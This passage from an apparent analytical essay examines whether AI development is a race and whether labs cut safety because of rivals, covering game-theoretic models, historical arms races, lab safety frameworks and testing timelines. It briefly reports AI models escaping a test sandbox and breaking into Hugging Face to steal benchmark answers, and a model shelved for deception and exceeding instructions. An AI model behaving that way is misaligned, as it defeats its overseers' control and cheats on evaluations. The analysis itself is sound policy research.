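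A company's attitude to rules that bind everyone is a better guide. A fish farmer who says he cannot afford to run his filter alone should welcome enforced filters across the whole lake. If he opposes that too, competition with his neighbours was not what stopped him. By this test, Hassabis's proposal for a watchdog counts in his favour, and so does Altman's suggestion in 2023 that developers might agree to limit their computing power. However, Altman did not say when, and he did not sign the Future of Life Institute's letter when it proposed a date a month later.

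## The argument that the race description is wrong or makes itself true

Companies that blame competition for their haste rely on the claim that AI development is a race. Some critics argue that this claim is inaccurate, because a developer that understood the danger would often do better to slow down. Others argue that repeating it is dangerous, because companies and governments that believe they are in a race may start one.

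### Whether hurrying pays

In December 2022, Katja Grace, who had led the reading group on Bostrom's book, published *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022). She wrote that people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it down, often because they thought somebody less careful would then win the arms race. Grace doubted that the payoffs were those of an arms race, and she compared three simple games to show why.

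In each game, two players decide whether to build, and a player who builds loses 1 unit. In her arms race, a player who builds alone also takes 10 units from the other, and if both build, neither takes anything. Building is the better choice whatever the other player does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. In her "suicide race", if either player builds, everything is destroyed and both players lose 10. Neither player has a reason to build, even if the other does.

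The third game lies between these two. If anyone builds, there is a 50% chance of destruction, and otherwise the arms race goes ahead as before. Each cell gives the average result for A, then for B.

| | B holds off | B builds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds off | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| A builds | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

A player that builds alone loses 1 up front and then has an even chance of gaining or losing 10, so it loses 1 on average. The player that held off loses 10 whether disaster strikes or its rival succeeds. If both build, each loses 1 up front and has a 50% chance of losing another 10. A player should therefore hold off if the other does, and build if the other builds.

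Grace chose a 50% chance of disaster only as an illustration, but her rules can be applied to any probability. Below 45%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both players build. Above 90%, neither player builds, whatever the other does. In between, each player wants to copy the other, so both building and both waiting are equilibria. At a 50% chance of disaster, a player should wait only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will too. At 70%, it needs to be only about 29% sure.

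One reader objected that policymakers and many AI researchers found the risk too speculative to outweigh the gains. In this game, one developer's doubt about the risk can lead both to build. Suppose A puts the chance of disaster at 50% and B puts it at 10%. B will build whatever A does. If A knows this, it expects to lose 10 by waiting or 6 by building, so it builds too. A developer that believes in the danger has a selfish reason to wait only if its rivals are likely to wait too, or if it thinks disaster is nearly certain.

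Grace thought people were easier to convince of the danger than her colleagues assumed. She pointed out that the median AI researcher in a survey put the chance of human extinction at 5–10%. With the payoffs in the table, that risk would still leave an arms race, but those payoffs make extinction no worse than losing everything to a rival. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 instead of 10, building alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of disaster passes about 8%. Grace's main point was that the answer depends heavily on numbers nobody knows.

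She also built a more detailed model in which players divide their effort between safety and speed, and half of one player's safety work also benefits the other. In her example, the rival puts all its effort into speed. An unaligned AI, one that does not share its builders' aims, has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. Even against such a rival, the careful player does best in the model by putting all its effort into safety. It then has no chance of winning, but its research takes the rival halfway to full safety, which roughly halves the 14% risk. The rival also has a 5% chance of spoiling the future even with an aligned AI, but this adds only about 2.5 points of risk.

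The result depends on the rival using the research. If the rival ignores it, the careful player has given up its chance of winning for nothing. Some of Grace's friends made this objection and added that the rival's values might be worse. Grace claimed only that her models were better than the intuition that everyone must race, not that they were good.

Grace returned to the subject in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) because people kept telling her that the companies were obviously racing. She compared them to cities dragging wooden horses through their own gates, each determined to get one inside before its enemies do. The cities are hurrying, but whether they should depends on what is in the horses. She therefore uses "race" for a contest in which going faster serves a player's interests. In the everyday sense, companies that hurry by mistake are also racing, and they can give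 up as much safety as companies that hurry for good reasons.

### Technologies with no finish line

In 2023 Alexander accused OpenAI of provoking a race, but he also questioned whether anyone could win one. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on his later blog Astral Codex Ten, he asked who had won the electricity race. Thomas Edison got rich, but the balance of power between countries stayed much the same, and every developed country now has electricity. He made the same point about cars and computers.

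Alexander thought AI was more like the stealth bomber than like nuclear weapons, because a country two years behind would still have AI, only worse. A country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and there is no slightly worse version that destroys half a city. When the United States built stealth bombers, its rivals had planes that were a little easier to detect.

He made an exception for a hard takeoff, in which a six-month lead might become overwhelming overnight. But he thought a developer would almost certainly lose control of an AI that rewrote itself so quickly, because nobody could test one version before the next arrived. Safety therefore matters most in the same scenario in which winning does. He complained that some people "want to have it both ways". They dismiss worries about alignment by saying that AI is just another technology, then say that a delay for safety would lose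 the race.

This is a strong objection to anyone who holds both views. The Trump administration came close to holding both in 2025. Its AI Action Plan began by declaring a race for global dominance, while Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. But the administration mostly meant a contest for customers, which the United States would win if the world ran on American technology. That position is consistent, but it is a much weaker reason to accept a serious danger.

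Alexander's choice between electricity and an overnight takeoff leaves out the cases in between. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century of technological progress in a decade "seems likely" if nobody agrees to slow down. At that speed, a country two years behind would be as far back as one twenty years behind is today. It would have some AI, but it could be at an enormous disadvantage in a war.

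A race to the bottom does not need a finish line either. Delaware never finally defeated New Jersey, and stealth bombers were products of an arms race. Alexander's argument undermines the claim that a country must win no matter what, but it does not show that companies competing for next year's customers will test their products properly.

Grace gave examples of restraint to counter the idea that people always build whatever is valuable. From the 1970s until the 2000s, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Countries with very different cultures have avoided cloning humans, apparently without an explicit agreement. These cases show that a valuable technology can stall for decades. They are a less reliable guide to AI because companies can already sell it widely, before anyone has agreed on what would make it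 too dangerous.

### Racing against rivals who were not racing

The race description can also be wrong about what the other side is doing. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) collects cases in which clever and well-meaning people hurried to build weapons because they had misjudged an enemy.

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept it secret for six years. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to start an atomic programme because they feared Germany would build a bomb first. The resulting Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American national income in its peak year. Hitler had decided against a similar effort in June 1942, partly because his experts thought it would take three or four years. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist on the project, learned in late 1944 that there was no German programme to deter, and resigned. He was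 the only scientist who did, and officials threatened to deport him if he told his colleagues why.

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, worked at the research organization RAND on the "missile gap", the imaginary Soviet lead that Emery-Xu and colleagues also used as an example. In 1958 American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred long-range missiles within about three years. Earlier in the decade, the United States had built up a fleet of more than 2,500 bombers in response to a supposed Soviet lead in bombers. In 1956 the Soviet Union had only 30 of the bombers that had caused the alarm, and they could not reach the continental United States. Soviet leaders made a similar mistake in the 1970s. They assumed the Americans would cheat on the treaty banning biological weapons, and built the largest biological weapons programme in history, although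 President Nixon had already ended the American one.

Belfield worried that people who feared dangerous AI would one day back an American sprint to AGI out of that same fear. He wanted them to first look for evidence of a rival sprint, such as leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing, large movements of computing power, or new government spending.

Readers pointed out that Belfield had the benefit of hindsight. In 1939 nobody could rule out a German bomb, and ignoring a real one would have been disastrous. He had also chosen cases that fit his warning. People sometimes underestimate their rivals, as the Americans did when they expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build its first atomic bomb. Belfield agreed that the scientists were arguably right to begin, and said he had not tried to show which mistake is more common. His cases show that very capable people can overestimate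 their rivals, but not that the current talk of an AI race makes the same mistake.

These cases are also weaker evidence of self-fulfilment than they might seem. Szilard's fear did not cause Germany to start a bomb project. The missile gap is a closer fit, because the Soviet Union began a large build-up about five years after the American one, but Belfield does not show that the American build-up caused the Soviet one.

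### How talk of a race could start one

Belfield's cases concern people who were wrong about a race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, had already considered whether talking about a race could do damage of its own. They separated three dangers:

- **The rhetoric alone:** Even if nobody is racing, officials may come to treat AI as a matter of national rivalry, which makes it harder to discuss risks openly or cooperate on them.
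- **A real race:** Competitors may cut corners on safety and governance, and the risk of armed conflict may rise.
- **A race that someone wins:** Whoever wins may hold more power than anyone can safely be trusted with.

They suggested describing AI development in ways that would encourage collaboration instead. They also acknowledged that the rhetoric reflected real changes, including competition between companies for a small pool of researchers and China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI.

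Grace's third game shows how the rhetoric could produce a race. Suppose that the chance of disaster is 50% and each player will wait only if it is at least 80% sure that the other will too. Both start out 90% sure, so both wait. Then a politician persuades each of them that the other is probably sprinting. Their confidence falls to 70% and both build, although neither the technology nor the payoffs have changed. Each player sees its rival building and concludes that the politician was right.

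Talk can create a race only between the 45% and 90% thresholds, where racing and waiting are both equilibria. Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms that can pause also has both equilibria in its middle range. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the only equilibrium, so someone who thinks AI developers are in one has little reason to blame the race on the people who describe it.

Rhetoric can also change the payoffs, or what people believe them to be. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* points out that Chinese leaders hear what American executives tell Washington. If those leaders come to believe that second place is permanent, they become more hostile, which can make a race more dangerous even if it was already under way.

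### The race with China as a "dangerous fiction"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who co-wrote the 2018 paper, published *The Most Dangerous Fiction* in 2025. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, he argued that US-associated people and organizations had constructed almost the whole story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance. He objects to the story about countries, and the headline of his article *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* adds that US companies are racing to build it. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) likewise says that the AGI race that exists is mostly between companies based in the United States.

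Transformer published the fullest evidence for this view in May 2026, in an article by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors. China's main national AI strategy does not mention AGI or superintelligence, and focuses on using AI across the economy. The Chinese government has not pooled the country's computing power in one project. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

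The article also describes who benefits from the race description. Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI had a $249 million defence contract, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch".

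The claim that China is racing to build AGI can be true even if it is self-interested. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Chinese developers also have less money and fewer advanced chips, so their smaller budgets may reflect those limits rather than their ambitions. DeepSeek put pressure on American companies with one cheap model, and a rival could do the same without aiming at AGI. There is strong evidence that China had no public, state-led sprint to superintelligence, but much weaker evidence on whether Chinese companies would race if they had the chips.

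The story's effects are harder to show. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that talk of an arms race has led American politicians to sacrifice regulation. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Senator Ted Cruz said that America had to beat China, and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". But companies usually oppose costly rules, and these companies might have found another argument if China had no AI industry.

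People also use the race story to support opposite policies. Anthropic wants to keep advanced chips out of China so that America wins, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by selling them there. This suggests that people often use the word "race" to promote a policy they already wanted. The Biden administration is a better example of the story's influence, since its officials told Axios that they calculated every move on AI to keep China from getting there first.

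Transformer also gives one example of the story's effect in China. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said the opening line of the American action plan had made it very hard for people there to argue for safety measures. This is what Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared would happen, though it is one person's account.

### A race without the word

The obvious reply to the self-fulfilment argument is that a race can exist whether or not anyone calls it one. The teams in the 2013 model never communicate, and they cut safety because of their payoffs, not because someone has told them they are racing. Similarly, a laboratory does not constrain its rivals when it stops calling its situation a race.

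Developers also need to discuss what makes them hurry before they can agree to slow down. Armstrong and colleagues described the race to warn about it, and proposed merging teams and building trust. Critics of the rhetoric tend to object to a different message, that one's own side must speed up and win. Listeners may confuse the two messages because both use the word "race". An official who reads that a small lead forces developers to cut safety could seek a treaty, or could seek a bigger lead, as Aschenbrenner did.

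### How to tell a self-fulfilling description from an accurate one

If the race description is accurate, rivals should increase their spending and secrecy even when they have heard little talk of a race. If it is self-fulfilling, they should do so after hearing such talk and cite it as a reason in their internal records. Developers who raced only because they believed a rival was racing should also slow down when they learn that it is not.

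The historical cases are discouraging, because correcting the false belief did not stop the work. The Americans kept building missiles after they learned in 1961 that the missile gap did not exist, and all but one of the Manhattan Project's scientists stayed after the German threat had gone. False beliefs may have started those programmes, but they don't explain why the programmes continued. Belfield suggested that large weapons programmes create their own supporters, whose jobs and budgets depend on continuing.

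Nobody in this debate appears to have tested the self-fulfilment claim directly for AI. He and Heeks reviewed the literature on an "AI cold war" and found critics who said that the story reinforces militarization, but a review of arguments cannot show that they are right. A 2026 collection of essays from Cambridge warned that the race framing could become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* looked for signs of a race between the United States and China. It found less secrecy and looser technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and noted that the United States had allowed some sales of advanced chips to China. Those observations help show whether the description was accurate in 2026, but not what it might cause.

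Researchers could fairly easily test the effect of the description in a laboratory. They could give two groups of players the same payoffs, tell only one group that it was in a race, and compare how much safety each gave up. Based on Grace's game, the description should matter only at intermediate levels of danger, so it would make sense to run the experiment at several levels. The players would be volunteers playing for small sums, so the results might not apply to executives or heads of state.

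For companies, the order of events gives a little evidence about whether the race description made itself true. Google announced Bard the day before Nadella declared that a race had begun, so his declaration cannot have caused the announcement.

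## What the record shows about firms cutting safety because of rivals

A company has cut safety because of a rival only if safety work slows the company down, it did less of that work, and it would have done more without the rival. In the 2013 model, it is only an assumption that safety work slows companies down. Most evidence about real companies concerns whether they did less safety work, and the most detailed reports are about OpenAI. There is much less evidence about what any company would have done without competitors, and a good deal of it comes from the companies themselves.

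### What safety work costs

OpenAI disclosed some of the training delays and computing overhead from its safety measures in 2026, after two of its models escaped from a locked-down test environment in July. The models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking, according to Fortune (2026). In August OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares models for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

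Computing power is one of an AI developer's largest expenses, so this is strong evidence that some safety work slows development. But the figures come from OpenAI, which had reason after the breach to show it was making sacrifices.

Other precautions take less away from what a model can do. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". A filter that blocks questions about making weapons, for instance, can leave a model just as good at writing code.

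The Chinese developer Moonshot gave up some capability when it removed material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for its predecessor. Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had. But the precaution was meant to lower that score, and the loss matters commercially only to customers who want that skill.

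The Kimi case is better evidence about restraint than about cost. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard may gamble on an unsafe system. Moonshot was behind the leading American companies, but it took a precaution. It also had a practical reason to act during training, because it planned to let anyone download Kimi. After that, it could no longer monitor users or withdraw access.

### How long OpenAI tested its models

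OpenAI's testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers of newer models were getting days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* gives both figures and quotes a current tester: "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." The Financial Times had spoken to eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). They said testing had become less thorough, with fewer resources for reducing the risks it found, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

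These articles, including Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), all retell one investigation, so they count as a single source. The accounts of eight people with direct experience are still fairly strong evidence that OpenAI shortened its testing, and weaker evidence of why. City AM linked the change to competition with Google, Meta and Musk's company xAI, but a journalist's description of the market does not show why managers set shorter deadlines.

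In July 2024 the Washington Post reported on the testing of GPT-4o (the Sun Journal reprinted the story). Three anonymous people said that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before those tests began. The Decoder quotes a source as saying, "We basically failed at the process," and reports that the team had one week for the tests.

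A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, confirmed that the schedule was compressed but said the team had completed the tests. A spokesman conceded that the launch had been stressful for the safety staff but denied that OpenAI had cut corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*. Both sides therefore agree that the team hurried but disagree about whether this made the tests worse, which is harder for outsiders to judge.

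The week also covered only part of the testing. OpenAI wrote in its system card for GPT-4o, a document describing the model's tests and known risks, that more than 100 outside testers had access to versions of the model from early March to late June 2024. They started about ten weeks before the launch and continued for about six weeks after it. This narrows the gap with GPT-4's six months, but it also means that OpenAI released GPT-4o before those testers had finished.

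The Wall Street Journal's *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart* (2024) reported that executives wanted to present GPT-4o before Google's annual developer conference, and that safety staff had nine days for their tests. OpenAI launched the model on 13 May, the day before the conference began. This is the most direct evidence that OpenAI shortened a safety test because of a named rival, but it rests on anonymous accounts. The executives seem to have wanted to take attention away from Google, and nothing in the report suggests that OpenAI would have lost its place in the market by waiting a few weeks.

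OpenAI tested GPT-4 for months, which fits the race argument quite well even though Google was also building large models at the time. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 by August 2022, before ChatGPT set off the contest with Google, and no rival had yet released anything as good. In the 2013 model, a team with a long and visible lead can take more precautions. The shorter testing that followed when rivals caught up fits the argument too. This change also fits other explanations, because OpenAI knew far less about testing such models in 2022 than it did in 2025.

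### Leike's resignation

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, resigned in May 2024 after disagreeing with the company's leaders about its priorities. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

Leike also complained, in remarks quoted by Lawfare, that in recent months Superalignment, the team he led with Sutskever, had been "struggling for compute" to do crucial research. OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power. The company dissolved the team almost as soon as the two men left.

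Leike knew what his team had asked for and what it had received, so his statement is good evidence that safety research was losing out inside OpenAI. But he gave no figures, and he was explaining a quarrel with his employer. His complaint was about long-term research, so it doesn't confirm the reports about shortened tests.

Leike's statement is weak evidence about the role of rivals. He blamed products, which a company would want to sell even without competitors. The best explanation, according to Lawfare, was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously, which would be a change of mind rather than a response to competitors. Leike joined Anthropic the same month. That fits Amodei's claim that a company's safety practices help it recruit, though one researcher's move is little evidence of how rivals responded.

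### Late and missing safety reports

Developers have also released models before publishing their safety documents. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-4o in August 2024, almost three months after launching the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, which serves the same purpose, about three weeks later. Google told TechCrunch that it considered the first release experimental (*Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports*, 2025). In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card in August.

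Anyone can check these dates, so they are more reliable than anonymous accounts of internal deadlines. Late reports show that companies put a launch ahead of informing the public. They are only weak evidence of less testing, because a company can test a model thoroughly and still report the results late, and a prompt report can describe poor tests. They don't show which competitor, if any, the company was worried about.

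### Rules that depend on what rivals do

Companies have linked their safeguards to competition most openly in their safety frameworks. By 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had all written that their safeguards might depend on what other developers did.

| Framework | Condition | What the company could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards while pressing the US government to act |
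| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | Decide not to adopt its own |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Lower its requirements in that area, subject to three limits |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Rivals lack strong safeguards and Anthropic has no clear lead | Continue without meeting the standards it recommends for the industry |

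#### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's framework applies to capabilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches the "High" level in biology, for example, if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. Before releasing such a model, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

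If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has released a system this dangerous without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements for that kind of danger. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

The reasoning behind the clause is that OpenAI's safeguards prevent fewer attacks if terrorists can already get help from a rival's model. But a second model may still add danger, because it may be easier to use or harder to trace. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Tegmark.

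The limits stop OpenAI from matching the worst developer, but that developer would still set the standard. If every other company adopted the same clause, each could lower its safeguards until they were only slightly better than the least careful firm's. Each might also honestly judge that its own change added little to the overall risk, like a fish farmer in Alexander's lake.

OpenAI's framework also lets rivals influence its decisions in a less visible way. When its internal safety group decides whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the "baseline risk" from other companies' models. The three limits on the special clause, including the duty to announce a change, do not apply to this routine judgment.

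The clause is strong evidence that OpenAI expected rivals to affect how much safety it could justify, but not that it has lowered a safeguard, since a company can reserve a right and never use it. The same document also contains evidence of a race to the top. OpenAI noted that its new reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had informed its criteria for which dangers to track.

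#### Anthropic's revision

Anthropic made the larger change. The May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready.

The promise had contained an exception since its first version in 2023, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. That version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being close to causing a global catastrophe. In 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

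In February 2026, Anthropic removed the implied promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to "a collective action problem". The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan told TIME that making unilateral commitments had not made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

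The new policy lists what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals, and separately what it recommends for the whole industry. It will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. But security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation. For "highly capable" models, which could roughly do the work of a large team of top researchers, Anthropic made three promises that depend on its competitors:

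- If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better precaution at a cost that Anthropic could also afford, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

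Anthropic has not committed to delaying in the case that worried Bostrom most, a close race against a careless rival.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. It now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. They first reacted negatively, but came to think it better for Anthropic to admit its limits than to leave in place a promise it would probably break. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, which could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. But according to Mowshowitz, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

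This is the strongest documentary evidence that rivalry weakened a company's safety rules, because Anthropic gave competition as the reason in the policy itself. Anthropic gave up its promise because it feared that rivals would force it to choose between pausing and falling behind, but it wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen". It did not remove any safeguard already in place. Competition was not the whole explanation, because Anthropic also faced a problem it would have had without rivals. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, said that some of the highest security standards were not currently possible, according to Williams and Freund.

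Anthropic softened the new wording in April 2026, adding that it might pause even where its three promises did not apply. By July, its *Responsible Scaling Policy* stated that it would "strongly consider" doing so, though neither change obliged it to pause.

#### Google DeepMind's wording

In February 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) called security against theft "a collective-action problem", because one company's precautions are worth much less if others do not take them. Under its framework that month, the company's adoption of its own protocols could also depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The framework did not define how similar those had to be or include a promise, like the one OpenAI made two months later, to stay ahead of the worst rival.

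In September 2025 Google DeepMind removed from its safety policy the statement that its adoption of safety measures might depend on others. It kept the argument that the measures would protect society effectively only if everyone took them. It published another version of the policy in April 2026, which *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged an improvement overall, though with little outside accountability. Google DeepMind's written policy thus became less conditional on rivals, while Anthropic's became more so. Because both companies faced much the same competition, the difference suggests that rivalry alone does not determine what a company promises.

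### A model that OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking with them (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

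This is strong evidence that a leading company can give up a release for safety reasons, even in a close race. It rules out the claim that competitors always launch whatever they have, but it is consistent with the 2013 model, in which competition reduces safety without eliminating it. Without rivals, OpenAI might have delayed more models, or delayed them for longer.

The decision also made some commercial sense. Customers do not want an assistant that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so safety here was part of what made the product good, as Brundage had suggested in 2015. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after the Hugging Face breach. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The delay probably set the company back by weeks but left it among the leaders.

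In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It has also said that pausing the training and testing of its most capable models put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI used that experience to argue for common rules, so it had a reason to stress the disadvantage.

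OpenAI's behaviour before the pause is harder to interpret. If a model had "Critical" cyber capabilities, the 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. After the July breach, experts told Fortune that OpenAI's models might already have reached that level. The company then paused part of its work and began rewriting the framework. A company should revise rules that no longer fit its technology, but outsiders have good reason to worry when it does so just as the rules start to restrict it.

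### Simulated races and company grades

Researchers have also watched people compete in Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as the leaders of countries and AI companies. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) looked for patterns in how players behaved, drawing on the experience of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years.

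They concluded that races were destabilizing and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Players often reached international agreements, but these were not always robust, and the interests of companies and governments were hard to reconcile. Cybersecurity and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

The games are useful for finding problems that a two-player model leaves out, such as a government and a company wanting different things from a treaty. But they are weak evidence about how much safety real firms give up. The designers decided how AI would develop and what would make it dangerous, and the players had no real money or lives at stake. The facilitators were also describing what they saw, with no comparison group playing the same game without rivals. Players in that group might have neglected safety too.

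For the July 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute gathered public information and companies' answers to a questionnaire on 33 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. A panel of independent experts then graded seven companies from A to F. Anthropic got the best grade, C+, followed by OpenAI with C and Google DeepMind with C−. Meta and xAI each got D, and the Chinese developers Zhipu and DeepSeek got F. No company scored above D for its plans to control AI more capable than people.

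These grades reflect the panel's opinion of how much the companies were doing on safety, not whether they were doing less than before. They partly reward disclosure, which disadvantages companies that do careful work in private or operate where firms publish less. The institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI, though it left the grading to outside experts.

The spread of grades is more informative about competition than the low average. Anthropic and Meta competed in the same industry and country, yet the panel gave them very different grades, so their leaders evidently had some choice. Rivalry may still have lowered every company's grade.

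### Separating rivalry from other causes

A company may test a model for less time because a rival is close behind, but it may also want to save money, believe the model is harmless, or have better tools. In writing about GPT-4o, The Decoder suggested that OpenAI's management might consider safety worries overblown for current AI. In 2025, OpenAI pointed to better tools. Johannes Heidecke, who ran its safety systems, said that automated tests allowed a good balance between speed and thoroughness, according to The Decoder.

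Each explanation predicts something else that an investigator could look for.

| Reason for shorter testing | What the company's records should show |
| --- | --- |
| A close rival | Deadlines move forward when a competitor's launch approaches |
| Cost | Testing shrinks even for products with no competitor |
| Confidence | Models with new abilities still get long tests |
| Better tools | Testers find as many problems as before, and no more appear after release |

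The reasons can also combine. OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it needed automated tests to keep up with more frequent improvements to its models. If it released each improvement quickly because of rivals, then competition was also part of the reason it automated the tests. Even so, the faster tests would be no worse if they caught the same dangers.

Comparing GPT-4 with a model from 2025 cannot separate these causes, because the tools, the models and the competition all changed in between. A better comparison would use the same tools to test two products from the same company, only one of which faced a sudden challenge from a rival. The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 could be such a challenge, since few American developers had planned for it.

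Suppose a company plans 60 days of testing each for a chatbot and a specialized scientific model that has no close competitor. After a rival releases a competing chatbot, the company tests its chatbot for 20 days, 40 fewer than planned, and the scientific model for 45, 15 fewer. Better tools or a smaller budget could explain the 15 days that both lost. If nothing else about the chatbot changed, the remaining 25 days are the best estimate of how much rivalry shortened its testing.

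The number of days spent on testing would not be enough to show whether a company cut safety because of rivals, since a well-automated test might do more in 20 days than an older one did in 60. An investigator would also need to know which planned tests the company dropped, which problems it found and left unfixed, and what its managers wrote when they moved the launch date. No company has published such records. Anthropic has promised to admit outside evaluators, who could collect them if their agreements let them see launch schedules as well as models.
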